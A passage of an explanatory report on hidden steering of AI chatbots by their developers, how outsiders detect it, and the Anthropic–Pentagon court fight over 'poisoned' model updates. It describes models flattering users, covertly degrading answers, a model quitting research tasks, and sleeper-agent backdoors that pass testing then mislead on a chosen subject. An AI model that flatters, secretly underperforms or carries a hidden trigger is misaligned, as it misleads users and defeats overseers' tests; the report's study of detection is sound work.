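The Times asked the same questions of a business version of Grok that lacks these editorial instructions. The answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. An agency that tested only the business version would have learned little about the version of Grok its staff use on X.

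Some of this steering was fairly open. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk wrote on X that he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own preoccupations. Anyone who followed Musk could have known about the change, but people who only used the chatbot would not have.

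Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers studying election advice found that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions the user could not see.

### Google's images and OpenAI's flattery

Some unwelcome changes have had no political purpose. In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, it made some of them Black or Asian, and it made similar errors with the American founding fathers. Google had introduced the image feature about three weeks earlier. After users spread the pictures on social media, the company stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. It restored the feature that August, at first for paying customers.

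Google had deliberately adjusted the pictures for a social aim, so this was steering, though the company plainly did not want the result. Critics saw a political agenda, while Google said it was trying to avoid the stereotypes that image generators tend to reproduce. They differed mainly in how they described the same decision.

OpenAI's best-known withdrawal was of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The company released it on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the new version aimed to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made the change in the later stages of the model's training. Users complained about the tone almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

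OpenAI blamed its weighting of feedback, which had given too much influence to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). It promised to refine its training and system prompts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised more safeguards for honesty.

No one seems to have intended the model to flatter users. But an aide who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether a draft amendment was sound would probably have got a warmer answer than the week before. Willison (2025) notes that this was one of five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch. This one stood out because of the flattery, but an update that made the model slightly more favourable to one side of an argument would have reached users in the same way.

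### A switch of models in mid-conversation

In September 2025, paying users discovered that ChatGPT did not always reply with the model they had selected. OpenAI had started to route some messages to stricter models, including one that users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety".

lex-au, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own investigation, gives the sequence. OpenAI had mentioned a routing system for people in "acute distress" in a blog post on September 2. On September 27 another user published evidence, drawn from technical data about the requests, that the service was redirecting ordinary conversations. A day later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing such a system.

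Turley, in a description reproduced by Willison (2025), defined the system's scope more broadly than the blog post did, saying it could act on any "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. OpenAI presented the switching as a safety measure and did not withdraw it. Subscribers could not turn it off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and some complained that the menu for choosing a model was now just for show.

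OpenAI's stated purpose was probably its real one, since people in distress had come to rely on ChatGPT. But the case shows that a developer can route messages by subject without telling users unless they ask.

### DeepSeek's forbidden subjects

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, limits what its chatbot will discuss. It has little choice in China, where rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's app became popular abroad in January 2025, users found within days that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and that it repeated the official Chinese position on Taiwan.

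The limits operate at two layers. In the app, users could see an answer start to appear and then vanish, which suggests an output filter. But people who downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own machines, where no such filter exists, still got evasions and official phrases on some of the same subjects. Those responses must come from training. DeepSeek kept the limits in its own service, but outsiders could modify the downloaded copies. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer such questions.

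This is the clearest case here of lasting political steering, and it was one of the easiest to find because people already knew which subjects to ask about.

### Claude Fable 5's silent limits

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building systems for training large models, and covertly made the answers worse. This is the case that comes closest to involving a developer's commercial interest. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

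Fable switched users to a weaker model for risky requests in biology and cybersecurity and showed them a notice, but it limited help with AI development without one. The AI development limit was present from launch, not added later. It does not fit neatly into one layer, because software selected the requests, much as a router does, and what Anthropic called "interventions" then reduced the model's effectiveness.

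Within hours, readers found the policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the launch announcement didn't mention the policy. In that announcement, Anthropic listed three other kinds of restricted request and promised to tell users when those restrictions applied.

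Anthropic said the policy was for safety, because it did not want to speed up other developers whose precautions might be weaker than its own. The LessWrong post also suggests a technical reason for the silence, which is that people trying to get round a safeguard learn much less from a slightly worse answer than from a visible refusal. Critics noticed that the policy also suited the company's business. Jeremy Howard, who had earlier tested Grok 4, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Both motives could have played a part, and an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

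A day after the launch, the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and announced that it would make the limit visible. Requests of this kind now go openly to the weaker model. The episode seems to have left some suspicion, and in November 2026 Anthropic had to deny that it trains Claude to sabotage work. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, points to a more innocent possibility in the company's own figures, where its model Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of one set of research tests. Users may find it hard to tell a model that gives up from one that its maker has told to hold back.

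Whether Fable's limit counts as covert depends on who has to be told. Anthropic had published it, but in a place few users would look. The limit applied to technical help, not political advice. Still, it shows that a leading developer was able and willing to make a model's answers worse on a chosen subject without telling the users asking, for a reason it thought good.

### Why the known cases are mostly crude

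| Case | Layer | Time before outsiders noticed | What gave it away | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Google blamed its tuning | About three weeks | Historically absurd pictures | Paused pictures of people |
| DeepSeek's limits, January 2025 | Later training and an output filter | Days after the app became popular | Refusals on well-known subjects | Kept them |
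| Grok on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | Probably a few days | Users read the prompt | Blamed an employee, removed the line |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Later training | Three days or less | The tone of the answers | Withdrew the update |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | Less than a day | Irrelevant replies in public | Blamed an unauthorised change, restored the prompt |
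| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | System prompt | About two days after the weekend update | The posts themselves | Apologised, rewrote the prompt |
| Grok 4's searches, July 2025 | Search, probably as a result of training | A day or two | Visible reasoning and search terms | Added a line to the prompt |
| ChatGPT's routing, September 2025 | Routing | Unclear; under four weeks from the blog post | Technical data about requests | Confirmed it and kept it |
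| Claude Fable 5's limits, June 2026 | Software that selected requests and weakened the answers | Hours | Anthropic's own system card | Apologised, made the limit visible |

Companies reversed the changes that embarrassed them and kept those they still had reason to want. Outsiders discovered these cases, either by seeing an answer that was obviously wrong or by finding a written trace that the company had left accessible. None came to light through a customer's contract, an official audit or, as far as is known, an employee who spoke out.

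That makes the list a poor guide to how often developers steer their models. The changes on record are crude because those are the ones people notice. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders catch one subtle change in twenty. If developers had made ten such changes, the chance that outsiders would have caught none is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. An empty record would therefore be more likely than not even if developers had made ten subtle changes, so it can't show that they made none.

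Slanted answers may also be harder to notice in a political office. Grok's replies about South Africa appeared in public, where thousands of people could compare them, and the flattery reached ChatGPT users all over the world. A House aide's conversation about a bill is private, and if the slant affected only that subject or that office, perhaps nobody would ever compare two answers.

Developers can also change a model more precisely than by adding a line to its prompt. In 2024 Anthropic found the part of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, and the model then mentioned the bridge in nearly every response. Platformer contrasts that careful engineering with the clumsy edit at xAI, and expects future interventions to be subtler and more personal. Anthropic made its change as a joke and announced it publicly. A weaker, unannounced change of the same kind would be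 much harder to spot.

None of this is evidence that subtle steering is common. Readers of the LessWrong post argued that hiding Fable's limit completely would have alienated some of Anthropic's researchers, and that a leak would have damaged the company far more than an admission. Those risks may be why Anthropic described the policy in its system card. They do less to deter a prompt edit that one employee can make.

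Grok's softened answer about misinformation in April 2025 is probably the best candidate on record for a subtle change. One news site discovered it by asking an old question again. The prompt was reportedly the same as before, and the new answer was cautious and presentable. Outsiders still do not know whether anyone at xAI caused the difference.

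## How can steering be told apart from ordinary bias?

A single slanted answer almost never shows whether anyone slanted it on purpose. Repeated tests can show which layer the slant comes from, which subjects it affects and when it began. Those findings can rule out some innocent explanations, but they don't show what anyone at the company intended.

### Six explanations for one answer

Suppose ChatGPT's summary of the AI Kill Switch Act for the House aide gives the objections twice as much space as the arguments for the bill. The text ChatGPT learned from may contain more objections, or the raters who scored its answers during later training may have preferred that kind of summary. The table lists these explanations and four others.

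| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The slant persists with search off, and other companies' models share it | Anyone with access to the models |
| Raters' tastes | The slant appears only after the training in which raters score answers | The developer; outsiders too, if it publishes both versions |
| A disclosed policy | A published rule predicts the slant | Anyone who reads the rule |
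| Search results | The slant disappears when search is off, or when testers supply the documents | Anyone, if the product lets users turn search off |
| The question or the user's history | The slant changes with rewording or in a fresh account | Any user |
| A deliberate, undisclosed change | The slant begins on a particular date, affects a subject in which somebody has a stake and spares similar subjects | Anyone who saved earlier answers; proof of intent requires the company's records |

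A developer could deliberately produce a slant by choosing the training data, instructing the raters or ranking the sources, so tracing a slant to one of these doesn't clear the developer. But an investigator who has traced it knows which records to ask for.

A model's memory of a user's earlier conversations is an easily overlooked source of bias. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Each asked the same election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This small shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone barely differed. Two aides from different parties could therefore get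 slightly different summaries of the same bill even if nobody at OpenAI had steered the model on that subject.

A published policy can also explain a slant. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewards Claude in training for treating different viewpoints with equal depth, and how it repeats the instruction in its app's system prompt. The Decoder notes that the rewarded answers can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and suspects that this is a response to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" chatbots. Anthropic has disclosed this steering, so it isn't covert. A policy of equal depth would not explain the aide's lopsided summary.

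### The Convovo study

A test shortly before the midterms found large, opposite leans in two models but did not establish their causes. Convovo, a conversational AI research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, ran the test on October 21, 2026. The team asked xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each. It used the companies' APIs, which let other software send requests to a model, and left web search on.

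*Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a study whose prompt began "Who should I vote for in the [race]? Name one candidate." and ended "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The prompt did not name the candidates, so the models had to find out who was running. When they chose a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. The two agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

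Those percentages exclude refusals, which were common. These counts follow from figures in Convovo's published data, as reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), an article from Taiwan.

| Result | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
| Total answers, with search | 1,437 | 1,437 |
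| Races refused all three times, without search but with candidates named | 43 of 479 | 441 of 479 |

Local politics had only a limited effect on the models' choices. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat if the Republican was involved in a controversy, such as claims of sexual harassment.

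The two models also drew on different sources. Grok's search results included the social network X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. Grok focused its searches on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up health care and abortion.

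The sources may not have caused the leans. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democratic candidate, which suggests that it leaned before it had read anything. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for material to support a lean they already had.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh ran 30 races with search off and the candidates named. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights" and that Grok's comes from its searches. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) points out that 30 races are too few to establish the causes. In the full run of 479 races (last row of the table), Grok also declined most of the time under these conditions.

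The conclusion about GPT is better supported than the one about Grok. GPT's lean persisted without search, so it can't depend on search results. Grok's refusals show only that it rarely expressed a lean, and it may still have had one. The new prompt also supplied names and parties, so the change in results can't be attributed to removing search alone. Even for GPT, finding the lean in the weights doesn't show that anyone intended it, because training data, raters' preferences and deliberate decisions can all affect the weights.

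Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text, very roughly 900 words in total) that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They may be routine directions for using the search tool or instructions on how to handle politics. Comparing the number of extra tokens with search on and off would help show which, and the company, now called SpaceXAI, could answer the question by publishing the text. It did not respond to TechCrunch in time.

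OpenAI replied that the study had tested a developer API with a prompt demanding a recommendation, and that this didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about voters, since both companies' consumer apps refused the same question, although Parikh later got round the refusals with simple prompts and received largely similar recommendations. The point applies less to governments, because agencies and contractors build their own tools on the API, and those tools may lack whatever makes ChatGPT decline.

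A developer's apparent motive is a poor guide to whether it steered its model. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in these midterms, which fits Grok's lean. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was putting no money into the elections, and OpenAI's model leaned further than Grok. TechCrunch presented no evidence that donations had shaped either model's answers.

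A single test also can't show when a lean began. In November 2025, users posted screenshots of Grok recommending a straight Democratic ticket for a sample Virginia ballot, and a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) got similar advice on a California ballot measure. A few screenshots are weak evidence, and the wording differed from Convovo's. But if Grok's lean did reverse within a year, a test in October 2026 could not show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

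### Asking the same questions every day

A change in a model's answers can be dated only if someone asked the same questions before and after it. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, some with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat", for a total of 12,606 prompts.

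The researchers sorted the questions by whether the answers should change with events. A question about the healthcare debate before 2024 should get much the same answer in July and November. They called such questions endogenous, because a change in the answer probably comes from the model. Answers to exogenous questions, such as which candidate voters trust on the economy, may also change with the news. Another 32 questions, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, had nothing to do with the election, so a change in those answers would suggest a general update to the model.

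Eight of the models had no internet access, and the researchers set their randomness to zero. To compare the answers, the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's embedding (u) lay from the average for the same model and question (v):

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A lasting jump means the model began to answer differently on the date of the jump.

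Such jumps occurred on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The last affected only GPT-4o's answers, and it occurred because OpenAI had moved the name GPT-4o to a newer version of the model. The researchers could not explain the other two. The September 3 jump affected several Claude and GPT models and was prominent in their election predictions but not in their answers about election procedure.

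The researchers' own software may have caused that suspicious-looking selectivity, because two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The study also switched to a different version of Perplexity's model on September 3, so someone may have edited the study's system that day.

On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted how voters would view Kamala Harris and commented that the figures reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, the comment referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A user would hardly have noticed such a small change in wording, but the researchers could detect the shift because similar changes recurred across many questions.

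This method can show that answers changed, but not whether they moved left or right, so somebody still has to read them. Gemini's answers fluctuated for no known reason, and a small slant could go unnoticed among those fluctuations. Cen and colleagues also had to use APIs, because the chatbots most people use limited the number of questions and personalised their replies. The team spent $33,482 on models and searches, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, an amount that a parliament or a large newspaper could afford.

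### Tests that developers write themselves

Developers also test their own models for political bias, but each company chooses the questions and decides what counts as bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote five versions for each topic, from neutral to emotionally charged on either side. GPT-5 graded the models' answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a valid reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

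OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among those that are could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased. The test also leaves out web search, which Grok's choices seemed to depend on in Convovo's study.

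Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, uses pairs of requests that take opposite sides of an issue, and a grader decides whether the two answers are similarly helpful, according to the company's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. The company chose 150 topics from American politics and tasks that range from formal writing to humour. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

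Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Anthropic published its questions, and its own models did not come first, which makes favouritism less of a worry. The company also compared Claude's judgments with GPT-5's, and the two agreed on 92% of a sample. But most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement.

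The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex or one side got better evidence. Claude's standard seems better for catching a selective summary, but a developer could raise its models' scores by choosing a more lenient grader.

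Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and 99% for its Claude 5.5 models that October. The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site, could not find which grader Anthropic had used for the October result or how many prompt pairs it had tested (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran its own 36 pairs on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic found 34 to 36 of them even-handed.

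A model can score highly and still have a narrow slant. If Anthropic's 150 topics count equally, a model that was completely one-sided on one topic and perfect on the rest would still score over 99%. Arguing either side on request, as the test requires, is also a different task from summarising a bill for someone who hasn't taken a side.

Outsiders who ask different questions can get very different results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and judged that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's scores, because a balanced answer can still get a date wrong.

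### No agreed neutral point

Calling an answer slanted requires a neutral point of comparison, and Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition.

A refusal can be evidence for or against bias. OpenAI's test counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, but the company cited ChatGPT's refusal to recommend candidates when defending itself against Convovo's results. These positions are consistent only if someone has already decided which refusals are justified.

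*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a Swedish study that used the positions of political parties as its baseline. Researchers compared just over 148,000 texts from six models with what the parties said before that autumn's election. Most of the models usually landed near the middle, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. However, the political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, and it shifts when parties change their positions, so a model that never changed could become biased by this standard after an election.

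Whether a claim is accurate doesn't depend on the parties' positions, but Axios notes that an accurate model can appear biased when the facts favour one side. Suppose eight out of ten independent engineers think developers could build the shutdown controls in the AI Kill Switch Act. A model that gave both views equal space would misrepresent the engineers, but giving the majority view four times as much space would look slanted to the bill's opponents.

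The US government has begun to set standards for political bias in AI. President Trump's order on "woke AI" requires companies that do business with the government to keep their chatbots free of political bias. According to Axios, however, the order's definition of bias tends to favour the government's own positions on contentious issues such as diversity programmes. A developer might therefore have to slant a model to comply. Antipov writes that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating ideological bias as a possible unfair practice, although the criteria are still in dispute.

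### Why a sudden change is stronger evidence

Testers can detect a change without defining a neutral answer, because they compare the model's answers with its own earlier ones. People who disagree about what belongs in a fair summary of the AI Kill Switch Act can still agree that ChatGPT gave four arguments for the bill on Tuesday and one on Wednesday.

Ordinary causes are also less likely to produce a sudden change. Training data and raters' tastes affect a model during training, and their effects then stay fixed until the next version. If the question, the user's history and the search results are the same but the answers have shifted well beyond their usual variation, somebody has probably changed the model or the software around it.

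An investigator can update the odds that a developer is steering a model by multiplying them by how many times likelier the new evidence is with steering than without it. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a developer is covertly slanting answers against AI regulation. A steady lean against regulation might appear in 90% of models steered that way and in 45% of models that nobody had steered. Finding that lean would double the odds to 2 to 100, a probability of about 2%.

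Now suppose the answers turn against the bill overnight, two weeks before a vote and with no announced update, while answers about other bills stay the same. If that would happen in 20% of steered models and 0.5% of the rest, the odds of steering rise to 40 to 100, a probability of about 29%. All these figures are invented. Under any plausible figures, the sudden change is much stronger evidence of steering than the steady lean, but it is still well short of proof.

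Comparing the AI bill with other bills helps testers tell whether a shift is specific to it. Suppose they score each summary from 0 (hostile to the bill) to 100 (favourable), and the AI bill's average falls from 50 to 42 overnight. If the average for ten bills that don't affect AI companies falls from 50 to 48, a general update could explain about 2 of the 8 points, leaving 6 specific to the AI bill. The testers should then repeat the questions with search turned off, because a newly published think-tank report could also have changed the answers.

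A developer could avoid this kind of detection by building in a slant before launch, when no earlier answers exist for comparison. Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 were present at launch. A developer could also introduce a slant gradually, or in a major new version that changes thousands of answers at once. Testers would then see only a difference between two versions, which could have many innocent causes. They would need the developer's training instructions and edit history to tell whether the change was deliberate.

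## What did the Anthropic case establish about a vendor's power over a model in government use?

Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off the copies of Claude that run on the Pentagon's national security systems. Evidence of this came out in 2026, after the Defense Department shut the company out of military work and the company sued. It was less clear whether Anthropic could hide something in its next model before handing it over, and two federal courts gave that possibility very different weight.

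### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It obtained these models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed these users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

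In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

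Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the company had to split the case because a 2018 procurement law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit.

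Both statutes are about sabotage and tampering, so the government had to defend the designations by arguing that Anthropic might interfere with Claude, not just that the company's terms were inconvenient.

### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

The department's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He also warned that the department would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

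On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of how a government takes delivery of a commercial model. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. If the department approves the model, it goes into use and isn't changed afterward. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so any change requires training a new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

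After delivering Claude to the government, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the tool cannot block or change an answer. Anthropic therefore had only the contract to enforce the two disputed limits. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have stopped it by technical means and probably could not have detected it.

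These facts come from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the department runs the systems and was well placed to contradict the declarations, and it offered no evidence against them. Its lawyers relied on one executive's description of the testing in their own argument. Michael had mentioned an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any tampering. The executives' account is therefore credible, although it does not come from an independent inspection.

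### From live interference to a poisoned update

The government changed its argument within weeks. On March 17 Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that live access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the department instead feared that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model, whose behaviour the company had secretly changed in advance to suit its own moral and policy judgments.

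Lin counted this shift among the signs that the official reasons were a pretext. She may well be right about the motive, but the second argument, about a poisoned update, is much stronger than the first, about live interference. Live interference needs a connection to the running model, which the Pentagon's deployment doesn't have. A poisoned update needs only control over training, which every developer has, and keeping the weights unchanged after delivery doesn't remove a slant they already contain.

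A poisoned model's behavior could look like live interference. Like the "sleeper agent" models, it could behave well in every test and then mislead an analyst about one subject, even though nobody had changed its weights in between. But its developer would have had to choose the subject beforehand, and could neither see whether the trigger had worked nor deactivate it.

Suppose the department receives a model in March that its developer can no longer access, and staff use it in September to compare bids for a logistics system. A developer with live access could slant the comparison after learning who had bid. Without that access, the developer would have had to train in a more general bias before delivery, such as a preference for products built on its own models. A general bias is less precise and gives testers more chances to notice it, but it could still affect the contract.

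Lin had several answers to the fear of a poisoned update:

- The department decides when to accept a new model, so there was no emergency that could justify punishing Anthropic before hearing from it.
- It tests each model before use, and it offered no evidence that those tests would miss a planted flaw.
- The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.
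- Nobody had given a concrete reason to think that Anthropic would do so.

The government lost the argument about testing because it failed to produce evidence. That failure doesn't show that the tests would catch a well-hidden trigger, and Lin didn't have to decide whether they would.

The government did cite an Anthropic executive's questions to a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. But the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to it. Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, the company had expected the department to call it for permission before making an exception to one of the limits. Such a call could matter a great deal during an operation, but it would have given Anthropic a say over the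 contract and no control over the model.

The government's behaviour also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. The day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month after Lin's ruling, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that a contractor doesn't become an adversary by insisting on its terms. The 2018 act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic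 was an adversary.

In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

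At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas was willing to set aside the fear of a live "kill switch", but suggested that the department still had a legitimate worry because the model is "unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines" and Anthropic's growing hostility in the negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

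Katsas and Swingle described different risks. An unpredictable model can fail without anyone intending it to, and every current model is unpredictable to some degree, so replacing Claude with a competitor's product would not remove that risk. Swingle's argument was about what Anthropic might do deliberately. It applies specifically to Anthropic, but it depends on inferring the company's intentions from its behaviour in a contract dispute.

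The court ruled for the department by two votes to one on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the act covers. That conclusion held whether the department or its contractors had built Claude into the systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

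The majority's account of the department's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same four pages that Lin had found thin. The two courts therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about how much evidence a secretary needs before acting on a suspicion, and less about what Anthropic could do to Claude. The "ample support" was for a risk, and neither court found that Anthropic had actually steered Claude. Lin noted that the government had no articulable basis for believing that the company had tried to interfere or planned to.

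Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it does, but that would make little sense in a dissent, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. If Anthropic has described the ruling correctly, an honest developer could lose its military business because it cannot prove that it will never misuse its control over training.

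The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling rejects the government-wide ban and the designation under the older law. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

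### The CDC's refused prompts

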